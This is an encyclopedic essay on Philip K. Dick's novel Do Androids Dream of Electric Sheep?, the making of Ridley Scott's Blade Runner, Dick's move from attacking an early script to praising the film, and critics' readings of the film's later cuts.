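# Blade Runner and Philip K. Dick's response to the film of his android novel

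## Dick's novel and the first attempts to film it, 1968 to 1980

Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) is based on the novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) by the American science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick. Dick publicly attacked an early script. He then read a rewritten script, watched about twenty minutes of special-effects footage and praised both. He died on 2 March 1982, before the film opened that summer.

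Dick wrote fast and for little money. By February 1972, when he addressed a science-fiction convention in Vancouver at the age of 43, he had written 36 novels and more than 110 short stories, according to Walsh (1972) in *Science-fiction...comes of age*. He told Mike Hodel on the Los Angeles radio programme *Hour 25* (1976) that his first published novel had earned him about $1,500 in some twenty years. Film options, which pay an author for the right to film a book within a limited time, were therefore welcome income. Producers held options on *Do Androids Dream* for most of the decade after its publication, but none of them made a film.

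### The novel

The story takes place in and around San Francisco after a nuclear war has covered the Earth in radioactive dust. Most animals are extinct or nearly so, and the authorities press the survivors to emigrate to Mars and other colonies. Every emigrant receives a free android, an organic robot that looks human. According to Sims in *The Dangers of Individualism and the Human Relationship to Technology*, the manufacturers first built androids to fight in the war and later adapted them to serve the colonists. Sometimes an android kills its owner and escapes to Earth, where bounty hunters kill it, or "retire" it in the official term.

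Rick Deckard is one of these hunters, working for the San Francisco police. Six androids of the newest and cleverest model, the Nexus-6, have fled Mars, and Deckard takes the job for the bounty. He wants a living animal but has only an electric sheep, which grazes on his roof and is increasingly demoralising to own.

Living animals are expensive because they are scarce, but they also have religious significance. The survivors follow Mercerism, a faith they practise by gripping the handles of a device called an empathy box. The user then joins Wilbur Mercer, an old man climbing a barren hill while unseen enemies throw stones at him, and shares the thoughts of everyone else holding the handles at that moment. The stones leave real injuries on the user. Caring for an animal is a public sign of the same empathy, and it also shows the neighbours what the owner can afford.

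Critics disagree about whether this religion helps its followers. Sims thinks the box restores lonely survivors' sense of one another. In *Entering the Posthuman Collective*, Galvan (1997) argues that it keeps people apart and easy to govern, citing a scene in which Deckard's wife Iran takes the handles and leaves him alone in the room. Late in the book a television host, himself an android, reveals that the Mercer on the screen is a bit-part actor filmed on a sound stage, but Deckard still has a vision of Mercer.

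No android can take part in this communion. The narrator explains, in roughly biological terms, that empathy belongs to creatures that live in groups, and that a solitary hunter such as a spider would starve if it felt its prey's wish to live. The androids count as solitary hunters. By the end of the book all six are dead. Deckard buys a goat with the first bounties. Rachael Rosen, an android from the company that makes the Nexus-6, sleeps with him to discourage him from hunting androids, and when that fails she pushes the goat off his roof.

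### How the test works

A Nexus-6 looks human and reasons better than some humans do, so the police use the Voight-Kampff test, which Dick spelled "Voigt-Kampff", to identify one. The examiner describes situations, almost all involving cruelty to an animal, and asks the suspect to respond. In one, the suspect must imagine watching a pre-war film on television in which the main dish at a banquet is boiled dog stuffed with rice.

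The suspect's body reacts before the suspect can compose an answer. Anyone who grew up with Mercerism considers the dish an atrocity and shows revulsion immediately, whether or not they want to. An android can imitate revulsion, but Sims explains that it needs a fraction of a second to do so. The examiner infers from that delay that the suspect is faking the feeling, and therefore lacks empathy and is an android, which Deckard may then kill.

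In Deckard's test for androids, the timing of an answer matters more than its words. He asks Luba Luft, an android who works as an opera singer, about a film that involves boiled dog. She replies that nobody would kill a dog, which is what a human would say, then asks whether the film was made in the Philippines. She has already asked what a wasp is, and she later confuses Currier and Ives, the American printmakers, with curried rice. Deckard cannot tell whether she is stalling, and he gets no usable result.

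Dick built a serious fault into the test. Before Deckard uses it on the new model, his superior, Inspector Bryant, warns him that psychiatrists in Leningrad believe a small group of schizoid and schizophrenic patients could not pass. These patients have flattened affect, meaning that they show little or no emotional response. A bounty hunter who tested one of them would kill a human being, and nobody would know until a laboratory examined the corpse's bone marrow. The marrow analysis is reliable, but a court ruling against self-incrimination prevents the police from forcing it on a living suspect. Sims cites the scholar Anthony Wolk, who traced the test almost entirely to J. S. Kasanin's psychiatric writings on schizophrenia. If Wolk is right, the overlap between android and patient was part of the test from the start.

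The test's questions have another weakness. Besides the dog, they feature a lobster in boiling water, a stag's head on a cabin wall and a nude woman on a bearskin rug. Galvan quotes the critic Judith Kerman, who remarks that indifference to such scenes would not distinguish androids from modern Americans. The test works, if at all, only on people who have learned to revere animals, and Galvan concludes that what passes for a human essence in the novel is largely cultural.

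The plot supports the doubters. When Deckard tells Luft that an android does not care what happens to another android, she answers that he must be one, since he kills them for a living, and asks whether he has taken the test himself. Phil Resch, a fellow bounty hunter, shoots her without a qualm, and the test shows that he is human. When Deckard kills the wife of Roy Baty, one of the last three fugitives, Baty cries out in anguish from the next room. Barlow (1991), in *Victimized Victimizers*, reads that cry as a sign that Baty has come a long way towards empathy.

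### What Dick meant by an android

Resch would not have surprised anyone who knew Dick's essays, because Dick also used the word "android" for human beings. In *Man, Android and Machine* (1975), he distinguished humans from androids by "a difference of behavior", regardless of whether a creature was made in a laboratory or born to a woman. An android in his sense is something that passes for one of us and does not care what happens to other living things, so a person without empathy is the same as a machine designed to lack it. Conversely, Dick wrote that if a machine interrupts its routine to help someone, that person will gratefully credit it with a humanity that no study of its circuits could find.

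Three years earlier, in the Vancouver speech *The Android and The Human* (1972), Dick had instead emphasized obedience and predictability as the marks of an android. He said that a person turns into one by becoming a tool for other people's ends. His example was a pigeon that inspected parts on an assembly line and received a grain of corn for each faulty one it rejected. Dick said that in the pigeon's place he would have cheated when he got hungry, whereas an android would starve before it rejected a good part, because it cannot make an exception. He also saw a parallel with schizoid people, who think their way through life where others feel, and recalled a man who said in all seriousness that he received "signals" from other people but could not send any until he had been recharged.

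The two accounts do not fully agree. A Nexus-6 that kills its owner and runs away is hardly obedient, so by the speech's standard Deckard, who kills because it is his job, is closer to an android than the fugitives he hunts. The fugitives still count as androids under the later essay's standard as long as they are indifferent to others, even if they rebel. Empathy is the standard the novel uses, and Dick returned to it when he explained where the book had come from.

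Dick traced his idea of the android to his research for *The Man in the High Castle* (1962), a novel set in a world where Germany and Japan won the Second World War. He told Hodel that the research took seven years and included the private journals of Gestapo men, which he could read only in the stacks of the university library at Berkeley. In a 1981 interview with the writer Paul Sammon, which Gallagher quotes in *Philip K. Dick on sex between humans and androids*, he described the men he had studied as highly intelligent but so defective in feeling that "the word human could not properly be applied" to them. This led him to the general problem of telling a real human being from what he called a reflex machine. He told Sammon that "android" was a metaphor for people who are human in body but do not behave like humans. He also worried that humans who won a war against such creatures might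 have become like them, a concern that shapes Deckard's story.

These statements are harsher on androids than the novel is. In its closing pages, Deckard finds a toad that he thinks is alive. When it turns out to be electric, he remarks that electric things have their lives too, "paltry as those lives are". Barlow thinks this may be Dick's definitive statement on the subject, and a more humane one than what he wrote about cruel deception in the essays. Barlow also notes that Dick nearly stopped writing about artificial people after this book. The androids of the later novels are humans who have lost their humanity.

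### From the first option to David Peoples

Film producers took an interest within months. On 29 May 1968 Lawrence Ashmead, Dick's editor at Doubleday, wrote to congratulate him on the sale of the film rights. *Blade Runner*, a production history on a Dick fan site, identifies the buyer as Bertram Berman, a producer who had no part in the eventual film. Dick's later account omitted Berman. He said that the director Martin Scorsese and the writer Jay Cocks were interested first but did not pay for anything, and that the producer Herb Jaffe then took an option. Ashmead's letter is evidence against this account, as is a 1968 self-portrait in which Dick mentions that a film company has bought an option.

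Jaffe probably acquired his option around 1973, and his son Robert wrote a screenplay. Dick found it so crude that he mistook it for a rough draft and offered to write the shooting script himself. Robert Jaffe flew to southern California to see him and admitted that he had written it under a pseudonym. On Hodel's programme, Dick said that he had threatened to beat Jaffe up at the airport for ruining his career, and had offered to return the $2,000 option money. By Dick's account, Jaffe was astonished to learn that science-fiction writers took their work seriously. Dick compared the script to a cross between Steve Reeves, the muscleman of the Hercules films, and Maxwell Smart, the bungling spy of a television comedy. In another interview, he said that Jaffe had only pretended to take notes, moving his pen a quarter of an inch above a sheet that already had printing on it.

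Dick enjoyed telling this story, and in the same broadcast he advised Hodel always to check the facts when a fiction writer tells him anything. But his contempt is clear. He said on air that he did not want the Jaffes to film the book without a decent script, and they never filmed it.

Hampton Fancher approached Dick in 1975. Fancher was an actor who had played about ten film roles and a hundred television parts. He hoped to direct and wanted a book with commercial prospects, though he did not care for science fiction. In Lofficier and Lofficier's *Detective Future Past*, a set of interviews with the film-makers, he recalled that not even Dick's agent knew where Dick was, that the novelist Ray Bradbury gave him a telephone number, and that three meetings led nowhere because Dick distrusted Hollywood. Van Hise's *The "Blade Runner" Screenwriters* adds that the book was under option until 1978.

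That year Fancher suggested the novel to his friend Brian Kelly, a former television actor, who secured the option within a day. Fancher guessed that Dick needed the money. Kelly took the novel to Michael Deeley, the producer of *The Deer Hunter*, who said it would not work as a film. Fancher summarized it in eight pages, and Deeley refused again. Friends, including the actress Barbara Hershey, then persuaded Fancher to write the screenplay himself. The screenplay took him almost a year, and Deeley accepted it.

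The studios liked the script but would not commit to it. Universal wanted a happy ending, but Fancher and the director Robert Mulligan, who worked with him on one draft, would not write one, and Mulligan left. Deeley showed the script to Ridley Scott in 1979, after Scott's success with *Alien*. Scott turned it down, then changed his mind in 1980. Fancher remembered that every studio in town called within two days of Scott's arrival, and the production company Filmways took on the project.

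Fancher's successive drafts dropped much of Dick's book. Mercerism was gone after the first draft, and the android television host went next. Deckard's wish for a real goat was still the main thread when Scott arrived, but it disappeared in later drafts. Fancher told Van Hise that the novel was "just a diving board premise to jump from" and that he could no longer see any similarity between the two. He was exaggerating. He told Lofficier and Lofficier that his first two drafts had kept closely to the book's themes, and that the last ones were about empathy, with a man setting out to destroy machines and finding them less mechanical than he is. In the novel, Luba Luft says much the same to Deckard. Fancher kept this problem but discarded the world in which Dick set it, with its animals and its religion.

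Fancher and Scott could not agree on the final changes. Fancher, who was a part-owner of the project rather than a hired writer, refused to write scenes he did not believe in. He said he would win an argument, and two or three weeks later Scott would raise the same point again. Fancher finally told Scott to find someone else, thinking Scott had too little time left to do it. Scott found David Peoples, a documentary film-maker whose unproduced screenplays had impressed Scott's brother Tony. Peoples dated his arrival to November 1980, but Fancher placed it about two weeks before shooting began. The November date fits better, since Peoples remembered that Filmways was still backing the film. Filmways withdrew late in 1980, when the budget reached $18 or $19 million, several million above its limit. Tandem and the Ladd Company took over the financing.

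Peoples, who later gave the film the word "replicant", had not read the novel and worked from Fancher's script instead. He thought the script so good that he told the producers he could not improve it, but he began making the changes Scott wanted. Dick, who was about to attack Fancher's script in public, did not know that a second writer was already revising it.

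## How Dick went from attacking the script to praising the film, 1981 to 1982

Dick attacked the script in a short article, "Universe Makers... and Breakers", which ran in a cable television guide for 15 February to 28 March 1981. His cable company, SelecTV, gave him a year of free service in return. The article is now in *The Shifting Realities of PK Dick*, a posthumous collection of his non-fiction.

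Its tone is mocking. Dick called Fancher's script "terrific" and said that it bore no relation to his book and was in some ways better. He expected the film to be "one titanic lurid collision of androids being blown up". Scott had told the magazine *Omni* that he found the novel too difficult to read, and Dick remarked that it had, after all, come out as a mass-circulation paperback. He wrote that nobody on the production had ever spoken to him, but that this was all right because he had not spoken to them either.

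Dick's jokes reflected a complaint about science-fiction films in general. He thought Hollywood had stopped bothering with stories because special effects departments could now simulate anything. He conceded that his novel would not transfer directly to the screen, because it was full of people talking and of Deckard's personal problems. But he wanted film-makers to use some of his ideas, "not just special effects of my ideas". He cited *Alien*, Scott's previous hit, as a film with dazzling pictures and no new concepts.

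The production was annoyed, Dick told John Boonstra, a journalist on *The Hartford Advocate*. *Philip K. Dick's Final Interview, June 1982* (Boonstra, 1982) drew on two long telephone conversations, in June and September 1981, and a small magazine, *The Patchin Review*, printed further extracts after Dick's death. In the June conversation, Dick said that people on the film had yelled at him for writing about "androids", which they called very dangerous talk, and had demanded to know how he had got hold of a script. He found the word hard to avoid because it was in the title of his own book. *Blade Runner 2* (Turan, 1992), a history of the production, explains that they were touchy because Scott thought "android" a cliché and half seriously threatened to take a baseball bat to anyone who used it on the set.

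Dick described this row in June 1981, when he was still miserable about the film, and the offending article had come out in February. The fan-site history *Blade Runner* must therefore be wrong to place the row after he had made peace with the studio.

### Dick's objections to the script

Turan says the shoot was scheduled to last fifteen weeks from 9 March, so it was nearly due to end by the June conversation. Dick had not visited the set and still knew only Fancher's version of the story.

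Dick conceded that Fancher's script had good things in it, but he compared Fancher to a jeweller who polishes an old ring until the patina its owner loved is gone. He felt that the book's subtleties and meaning had disappeared, leaving "a fight between androids and a bounty hunter". He also disliked the hero. The British Film Institute's essay *Blade Runner* quotes his description of an early script as "Philip Marlowe meets the Stepford Wives", a reference to Raymond Chandler's private detective and the robot housewives of Ira Levin's thriller. The comparison to Marlowe, at least, was fair. Fancher told Turan that he had written Deckard for Robert Mitchum, as a worn-out man with scars and hangovers who got up and did his job.

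According to Time's *That Old Feeling*, Dick also found the animals missing from the script he had obtained. Fancher dropped Deckard's longing for a goat only after Scott joined the project, so the script Dick despised was probably a late draft, close to the one Peoples thought too good to improve.

Dick was calmer about Scott. He told Boonstra that Scott had a visual sense rather than a narrative one, and that this was no insult to a film director. But an author who thought the same way, he said, would reduce his work to a simple outline on which others could hang effects. Dick's agent, Russell Galen, urged him to visit the sets. Dick called the invitation a Chinese finger-trap: if the sets were as marvellous as Galen said, he might start to believe that sets and effects were everything. He kept putting the visit off. He told Boonstra he had imagined hearing Harrison Ford use the words "dead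 android" in a threat, then leaping across the set and seizing Ford by the throat.

The worry affected his health. He was drinking two wine glasses of scotch a night and taking aspirin constantly, and at the end of May 1981 he began to bleed internally. Paul Sammon, a journalist covering the production, recalled in LAist's *Philip Dick wasn't crazy about his novel being adapted into 'Blade Runner'* that Dick used him as a spy on the set and would only call the film "Road Runner".

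By contrast, Dick said that Capitol Pictures, a small company adapting his story "Second Variety", treated him like a human being. The company sent him every script change and asked for his opinion.

### The novelization

The quarrel was also about money. The producers wanted a novelization, a book written from the screenplay and sold alongside the film, and offered Dick the job with a share of the merchandising. In return, he said, they required him to suppress *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* His agency calculated that the novelization would earn him at least $400,000, while a reissue of the novel would earn about $12,500.

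Dick chose to have the original novel reissued rather than write a novelization of the film. He and his agency thought the original was a good novel, whereas the novelization had to appeal to twelve-year-olds and stick to the screenplay, which left him nothing to invent. He compared the job to a punishment in Dante's *Inferno*, with a writer condemned to turn his best novels into hack work forever. His debts were paid and he wanted little, so he had little need for the money. Projections for the novelization ran from two million to six million copies, but he thought a book of that kind took a talent he might not have, in which case he would have debased himself for nothing.

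Dick instead wrote *The Transmigration of Timothy Archer*, a realistic novel based on the death of his friend Bishop James Pike in the desert. It paid $7,500. Its subject has something in common with that of his android novel. Describing the climax to Boonstra, Dick said that the bishop's death reduces the woman at the centre of the book to a machine, and that a Sufi scholar later makes her human again.

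The producers kept pressing Dick's side to let another writer, such as Alan Dean Foster, produce the novelization. At one point they threatened to withhold the film's logo and stills, and to stop the publisher from calling Dick's book the novel on which *Blade Runner* was based. Eventually the two sides agreed to reissue Dick's original text. Del Rey published it in May 1982, two months after Dick died, with the film's poster on the cover, *Blade Runner* as the title and Dick's own title in parentheses underneath. According to the fan-site history, that edition sold more than 325,000 copies, the most that any edition of his work had sold.

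### The news item and the new script

Sometime between June and September 1981, Dick saw a KNBC news segment about the effects Douglas Trumbull's company was making for the film. "It was my own interior world," he told Boonstra. He wrote to the station, which passed his letter to the Ladd Company. The Ladd Company then sent him the current screenplay, Peoples's draft of February 1981.

Dick read the revised script without knowing that a second writer had worked on it. He thought it sensational, "still Hampton Fancher's screenplay, but miraculously transfigured". He then looked through the novel again and decided that the two reinforced each other, so that someone could start with either and enjoy the other. He was amazed that Peoples had made some of the scenes work, and said that the script had taught him things about writing. His model of a good adaptation was *The Man Who Fell to Earth*,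 Nicolas Roeg's film of a Walter Tevis novel. He had thought Fancher's earlier script its exact opposite, but he now ranked *Blade Runner* alongside Roeg's film.

He told Van Hise much the same for the magazine *Starlog*, about a week after the script arrived. *The Starlog Project* (2010), a blog that describes the magazine issue by issue, quotes him as saying there would now be "a coherent storyline", not just special effects. This answered his complaint in the SelecTV article.

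According to Turan, Peoples had made two large changes. He replaced much of the physical danger to Deckard with a plot built on clues, in the manner of *Chinatown*, and he made Deckard's opponents more human. The clues are unlikely to have overcome Dick's dislike of a stock detective, since they gave Deckard more detecting to do. The second change matters more, because it makes the story more than a fight and gives Deckard a reason to be troubled by his work, as he is in the novel.

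Dick also liked the cast, based on photographs he had seen. He said he would have picked Sean Young out of a hundred women to play Rachael. He thought Rutger Hauer, who played the fugitives' leader Roy Batty, looked like the "Nordic superman" that Hitler had promised would come out of the laboratory. This was high praise, because Dick's idea of the android had begun with his reading about the Nazis.

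### The October letter

On 11 October 1981 someone told Dick that a Channel 7 programme called *Hooray for Hollywood* would include a segment on the film. He watched the programme and wrote to Jeff Walker at the Ladd Company that night. Letters of Note, a website that publishes correspondence, reproduces the letter in full.

Dick borrowed Ford's word from the programme and called the film "futurism" rather than science fiction or fantasy. He described it as super realism, so gritty and detailed that his ordinary surroundings seemed pallid afterwards. He wrote that science fiction had been deteriorating for years and had become "inbred, derivative, stale", and that nothing its writers had done, alone or together, matched this film. He thought that Scott's team might have created a new form of art, and he predicted that the film would revolutionize ideas of what science fiction could be. He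 wrote, "My life and creative work are justified and completed by BLADE RUNNER." He also promised Walker that the film would be an enormous commercial success.

Dick's forecast of commercial success was wrong. According to the British Film Institute's essay, the film met mixed reviews and lukewarm crowds, and failed to earn back its $28 million budget. His forecast about its influence proved more accurate, although that took years and the arrival of home video.

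The letter also shows how much Dick's view had changed. In February he had complained that pictures were driving out stories, but in October he hardly mentioned the story and praised the film's look, based on a television segment. He had foreseen something like this in June, when he refused to go near the sets.

Dick had already read Peoples's script and praised it to Boonstra in September, so the October programme came too late to change his mind entirely, although Letters of Note says it did. The broadcast he described to Boonstra was on KNBC, which is Channel 4 in Los Angeles, while the October programme was on Channel 7, KABC. He evidently saw two programmes: a news item that led him to the script, and a second one a few weeks later that prompted the letter.

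### The effects reel

The private screening took place around the end of 1981. The British Film Institute dates it to late 1981. Sammon writes in *What Philip K. Dick Really Thought of 'Blade Runner'* that Dick had barely two months to live at the time, which would put the screening at the very end of December or in early January.

David Dryer, one of the effects supervisors, told Sammon about Dick's visit. The production office asked Dryer to assemble a reel of the best shots and sent a chauffeured limousine to fetch Dick from Santa Ana. Dick, who brought a woman friend, arrived in a bad temper, questioned Dryer, and told him that he had been very unhappy with the script. A tour of the workshop, with its paintings and models, did not impress him. By then Dick had been praising Peoples's script for about three months, so he was presumably still complaining about Fancher's, unless Dryer confused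 two periods in his memory.

After a meeting with Scott, Dick watched the reel in the effects company's screening room, which used the large 70 mm film format and had a sound system that made the floor rumble. Vangelis had not yet delivered any music for the film, so Dryer played some of the composer's old albums. Dick sat motionless for twenty minutes. When the lights came up he asked to see the reel again, and after the second showing he asked Dryer how it was possible. He said the images were not exactly the ones he had imagined when he wrote the book, but they had the same texture and tone.

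Dick phoned Sammon afterwards, told him these were the greatest twenty minutes he had ever experienced, and asked where he could buy a Deckard action figure. He remained enthusiastic despite a friendly disagreement with Scott that day over what the replicants were.

Dick wrote in the same spirit to a correspondent, Kris Hummel, in January 1982. He told her that he had seen about twenty minutes of the film and that it was "super; I'm not kidding". He expected the studio to show him a rough cut in late February, although he understood that the production was behind schedule.

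### Why he changed his mind

Dick told Boonstra that the "David W. Peoples screenplay" had changed his attitude, and the order of events supports his account. He refused every invitation to be wined and dined while he hated the script, and he accepted the limousine only months after he had read a better one. His letters to Hummel also support his account, because he had no need to flatter the studio in private. He still had reasons to wish the film well by then, since a reissue tied to it was coming out, but the studio's hospitality cannot have started the change. The studio would have done better to send him the new draft in the spring. It already existed while subscribers were reading his SelecTV article, and he spent months raging at a version that Peoples had replaced.

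He was less reliable about how the script had improved. He speculated to Boonstra that his refusal to let the novel disappear had sent the film-makers back to it, because they knew audiences could compare the two. The dates make this unlikely. Peoples finished his draft in February 1981, and in June Charles Platt, the editor of *The Patchin Review*, described the refusal as recent, though negotiations may have begun earlier. But Dick also believed that the producers had recruited Peoples by showing him the novel, whereas Peoples worked from Fancher's script and had not read the book.

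Peoples thought that Dick had given him too much credit and been unfair to Fancher. He told Van Hise that the script was "basically Hampton's". He described a meeting where Scott proposed a scene between Deckard and another policeman, Holden. While Peoples was working out the dialogue in his head, a production executive fetched one of Fancher's old drafts and began reading out the same lines. Peoples was being generous to Fancher, who had become his friend, and Fancher was equally generous in return, saying that Peoples had found original ways to do things he himself had thought could not fit into the story. Dick at first saw the script as Fancher's screenplay transfigured, which fits both men's accounts better than his later habit of giving Peoples all the credit.

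Dick thought the script had turned back towards the novel. Peoples replied that this was "just the force of his ideas turning everybody back", and that it was not unusual for scripts to drift away from a book and return to it. His explanation is plausible for the question that interested him most, when somebody counts as a person, because he could have found it in Fancher's drafts. It is less convincing for the script as a whole. Peoples said that the book was often in Scott's mind, particularly its animals, but Scott had found it too difficult to read, and Peoples admitted that they never managed to make the animals important. So the script that delighted Dick still lacked much of what he had missed in the earlier one.

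The footage probably explains some of Dick's change of mind. He had recognized his own inner world in it on the television news before he read Peoples's draft, and he started the script hoping to like it.

### What Dick did not live to see

Dick told Boonstra that the excitement had worn him out and that he could not work on his next novel, *The Owl in Daylight*. He expected a gala premiere and was not looking forward to wearing a black tuxedo. Galen remembered him waiting for the film "like a kid on Christmas Eve". In late February, when he had hoped to see the rough cut, he had a massive stroke. He died in hospital on the morning of 2 March 1982, aged 53. The film opened in the United States on 25 June, according to the encyclopedia entry *Blade Runner*.

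Dick had seen two television segments, some stills and the effects reel, and had read an outdated draft of the script. Peoples told Van Hise that the story had changed since that draft, and that a couple of times he had written material that Scott was to shoot the same day.

The novelist Norman Spinrad did see the finished film. In his *Starlog* review, *Blade Runner*, he admitted he had gone in expecting the worst, partly because the advertisements mentioned the soundtrack album but not Dick. He disliked Ford's voice-over but judged the film essentially true to the novel.

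Platt took a darker view when he published the June conversation in the autumn of 1982. The released film had lost many of the scenes that developed its characters and gained a voice-over and a happy ending. He suggested that Dick's original perceptions of the project and the people managing it may have been more accurate than his later ones. The missing character scenes are his best evidence, because Dick had written in the SelecTV article that his characters' conversations and Deckard's personal problems would be lost in the film.

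## What the films made of Dick's androids, 1982 to 2026

The finished film's opening text explains that the Tyrell Corporation makes artificial people, called replicants, by genetic engineering, and that the colony planets use them as slave labour. They are stronger than humans and at least as intelligent as the engineers who designed them. After a group of Nexus-6 replicants mutinied, the authorities banned replicants from Earth, and police called blade runners shoot any they find. In the Los Angeles of 2019, Rick Deckard has to "retire", or kill, four of them: Roy Batty, Pris, Zhora and Leon.

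Peoples got the word "replicant" from his daughter, who was studying microbiology at UCLA. He told Van Hise that he had called her to check the genetics in the script, and she started talking about replicating cells. He wanted a new word because jokes had made "android" meaningless. But Dick had also used "android" for cold-hearted people. "Replicant" can't have that meaning because it describes how a body was made, which Dick thought beside the point.

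The title "Blade Runner" came from Alan Nourse's 1974 novel about smugglers of medical supplies, not from Dick. The producers bought it after Fancher came across William Burroughs's film treatment of the novel. Spinrad complained in his review, *Blade Runner*, that the name made no sense for a man who hunts androids.

### Rachael's test

In the film, Deckard's superior, Bryant, explains that the replicants' designers copied human beings in everything except emotion. They worried that replicants would develop emotions of their own after a few years, so they gave the Nexus-6 a four-year lifespan as a fail-safe. Dick's androids, by contrast, are dangerous because they cannot feel. Fitting, in *Futurecop: The Neutralization of Revolt in "Blade Runner"* (1987), points out that they also live for four years, but only as a side effect of how they are made, and that their short lifespan plays no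 part in what they want. In the film it drives the plot, because Batty's group has come to Earth to get Tyrell to extend their lives.

The police still rely on the Voight-Kampff test. Tyrell asks Deckard to try it on a human being first and offers his assistant, Rachael. Deckard points a machine at her eye and asks about a calfskin wallet, a boy with a butterfly collection and a killing jar, a wasp on her arm and, eventually, the banquet of boiled dog from the novel. He normally needs twenty or thirty questions to identify a replicant, but he needs more than a hundred for Rachael, who does not know that she is one.

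Rachael's false memories probably explain the number of questions. The test depends on catching faked feelings, and she is not faking, because Tyrell has given her his niece's memories and she answers as the woman she believes she is. The film-makers also kept the novel's questions about animals but dropped Mercerism, the religion that gave those questions their force. Real animals are rare and expensive in the film's Los Angeles, but nobody seems to revere them, so it is unclear why a person there would flinch at a calfskin wallet.

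Tyrell implanted the memories to make replicants easier to control, not to beat the test. He tells Deckard that they have only a few years to gather experience and that a past cushions their emotions. He then says that his company's goal is commerce and its motto is "More human than human". Eldon Rosen, his counterpart in the novel, makes a similar excuse in a passage Fitting quotes. Rosen says that the colonists wanted ever more human androids and that a competitor would have made them if he had not.

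Rachael later goes to Deckard's flat with a photograph of herself and her mother. He recites memories she has never told anyone, including one about a spider outside her window, and tells her that they belong to Tyrell's niece. She leaves in tears. Dick's novel mentions false memories only in passing, as something manufacturers had tried because they wrongly believed it would change an android's test results. In the novel, Rosen claims that Rachael does not know she is an android, which is hard to believe once she admits to having slept with nine bounty hunters before Deckard. The film's Rachael really has been deceived, and her distress is the first strong sign that a replicant can suffer.

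### Less than human or more

One scene in the novel makes clear what its androids are like. Three of them are hiding with John Isidore, a lonely man damaged by radiation, when he finds a live spider. Pris cuts off its legs one by one to see whether it can walk with fewer, while Isidore watches in horror. Fitting considers the scene crucial, but the film has nothing like it. The film turns Isidore into J. F. Sebastian, a genetic designer with a disease that ages him early, so he and the replicants both have short lives.

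The film's replicants are attached to one another and hoard family photographs, as if to give themselves a past. They also kill. When a blade runner tests Leon, Leon shoots him at the second question, and Batty crushes Tyrell's skull. But the humans are hardly warmer. Bryant calls replicants "skin jobs". Deckard shoots Zhora in the back as she runs through plate glass, and when Rachael tries to leave his flat he stops her and makes her kiss him. In Dick's novel, it is Rachael who seduces Deckard, to protect other androids.

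Batty's last scene completes the reversal. He has chased Deckard across the rooftops and left him hanging from the edge of a building. As Deckard loses his grip, Batty pulls him up. Then he sits down in the rain, describes battles and lights he has seen in space, and says that these moments will be lost "like tears in rain". Batty's memories, unlike Rachael's, are his own. He dies because his four-year lifespan has ended, while Deckard, who was supposed to kill him, watches. Rutger Hauer rewrote the speech and took it to Scott before they filmed it.

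Dick and Scott had disagreed about this on the day of the effects reel. In an account that Fitting quotes, Dick told Sammon that the replicants in his novel were cruel, cold and heartless, did not care what happened to other creatures, and were "essentially less than human". He said Scott saw them as "supermen without wings".

Dick's own writing gives Scott's side more support than that remark suggests. Batty on the roof is much like the machine in *Man, Android and Machine* that earns human gratitude by stopping to help. Dick also admired the ending he read in Peoples's draft, calling the rewritten confrontation "a moving, wonderful sequence". He and Scott differed over what artificial people are like to begin with, but were much closer on what would make one of them human.

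### Spinrad's reading and Fitting's

Spinrad based his defence of the film on this point. He thought that, despite changes to the setting, characters and plot, the film kept the novel's essential story, in which Deckard comes to see replicants as human, and replicants designed without emotion develop feelings and finally empathy. He argued that in both works a human is any thinking being that can feel for another, whether born or manufactured, and an android is one that cannot. He wrongly thought it obvious that both screenwriters had read the book. Peoples had not, but this hardly weakens the argument, which is about the finished film.

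It does pass over what happens to the replicants, which is where Fitting started. He argued that Deckard's killings in the novel are a moral problem that never goes away. Mercer tells Deckard that the work is wrong and that he must do it anyway, and the book ends with Deckard still in doubt. The film turns the androids into victims and then has Deckard hunt them down. In the original voice-over, Deckard likens Bryant to the kind of man who once used racial slurs for black people, and Batty tells Deckard that living in fear is what it means to be a slave. If the replicants are runaway slaves, Fitting wrote, a decent audience should be on their side from the start. Instead it watches them die at length, Zhora in slow motion, and may sympathize fully only when they are dead. Viewers' anger at a rich man like Tyrell ends up directed at the people who rebelled against him.

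Other critics had found redemption in Batty's mercy. Fitting asked what would have happened if Batty had not died a minute later. Deckard, or another policeman, would have had to kill him, and if Deckard had refused, nobody would have overlooked Rachael. The objection is a good one, because Batty's change of heart does the authorities no harm, and the only replicant who gains any freedom from it is Rachael, who leaves as Deckard's companion.

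Fitting is less convincing about the audience. He admits that the long scenes among the replicants sometimes threaten to overwhelm any sympathy for Deckard, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that viewers hold back until the replicants are dead. He also relies heavily on the film's last minutes, which Scott later removed, in which Deckard and Rachael escape to the countryside and Deckard, as Fitting sees it, collects his reward.

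### The versions of 1982, 1992 and 2007

Test audiences in Denver and Dallas saw a rough version of the film in March 1982, the month Dick died, and found it hard to follow. The financiers then had a narration written for Deckard, which Harrison Ford recorded under protest and which supplies most of the film's explanation. They also added a happy ending, a drive through green country during which Deckard explains in voice-over that Rachael, unlike other replicants, has no fixed date of death.

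Spinrad thought this ruined the best line in the film. Gaff, a policeman who could have killed Rachael, has just told Deckard that it is too bad she won't live, "but then, who does?" The line connects the replicants' four-year lifespan to everyone's mortality, but the narration then exempts Rachael from that limit. The voice-over also weakens Batty's death scene. Deckard supposes that Batty had come to love life, "anybody's life", which spells out Dick's idea of empathy after the scene had already made it plain.

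Spinrad suggested that a reissue could greatly improve the film just by cutting the narration, and ten years later Warner Bros. cut it. A Los Angeles cinema had shown the rough version in May 1990 without at first realizing what it was. Further screenings sold out, and although Scott disowned that print, its success persuaded the studio to release a Director's Cut in 1992. This version has no voice-over and ends as the lift doors close on Deckard and Rachael. It leaves open whether they have years together or very little time, and Deckard no longer seems to have won a prize.

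The Director's Cut also adds a shot of a few seconds in which Deckard daydreams of a unicorn running through a forest. Gaff makes origami figures, and in every version Deckard finds a paper unicorn outside his flat as he leaves with Rachael. In the 1982 version, the paper unicorn meant only that Gaff had been there and had let her live. With the daydream added, it suggests that Gaff knows what is in Deckard's head, just as Deckard knew about Rachael's memory of a spider. That would mean Deckard's memories are implants and he is a replicant himself.

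The Final Cut of 2007, the only version over which Scott had full artistic control, includes the full dream. It also includes the extra violence from the 1982 international release and new footage of Joanna Cassidy for Zhora's death. Scott removed the ending that Fitting disliked, but he kept and added to the killings that Fitting had objected to. In 2021 Scott told the podcaster Marc Maron that he had altered the film mainly because he had an idea for a sequel in which Deckard was a replicant who could have children.

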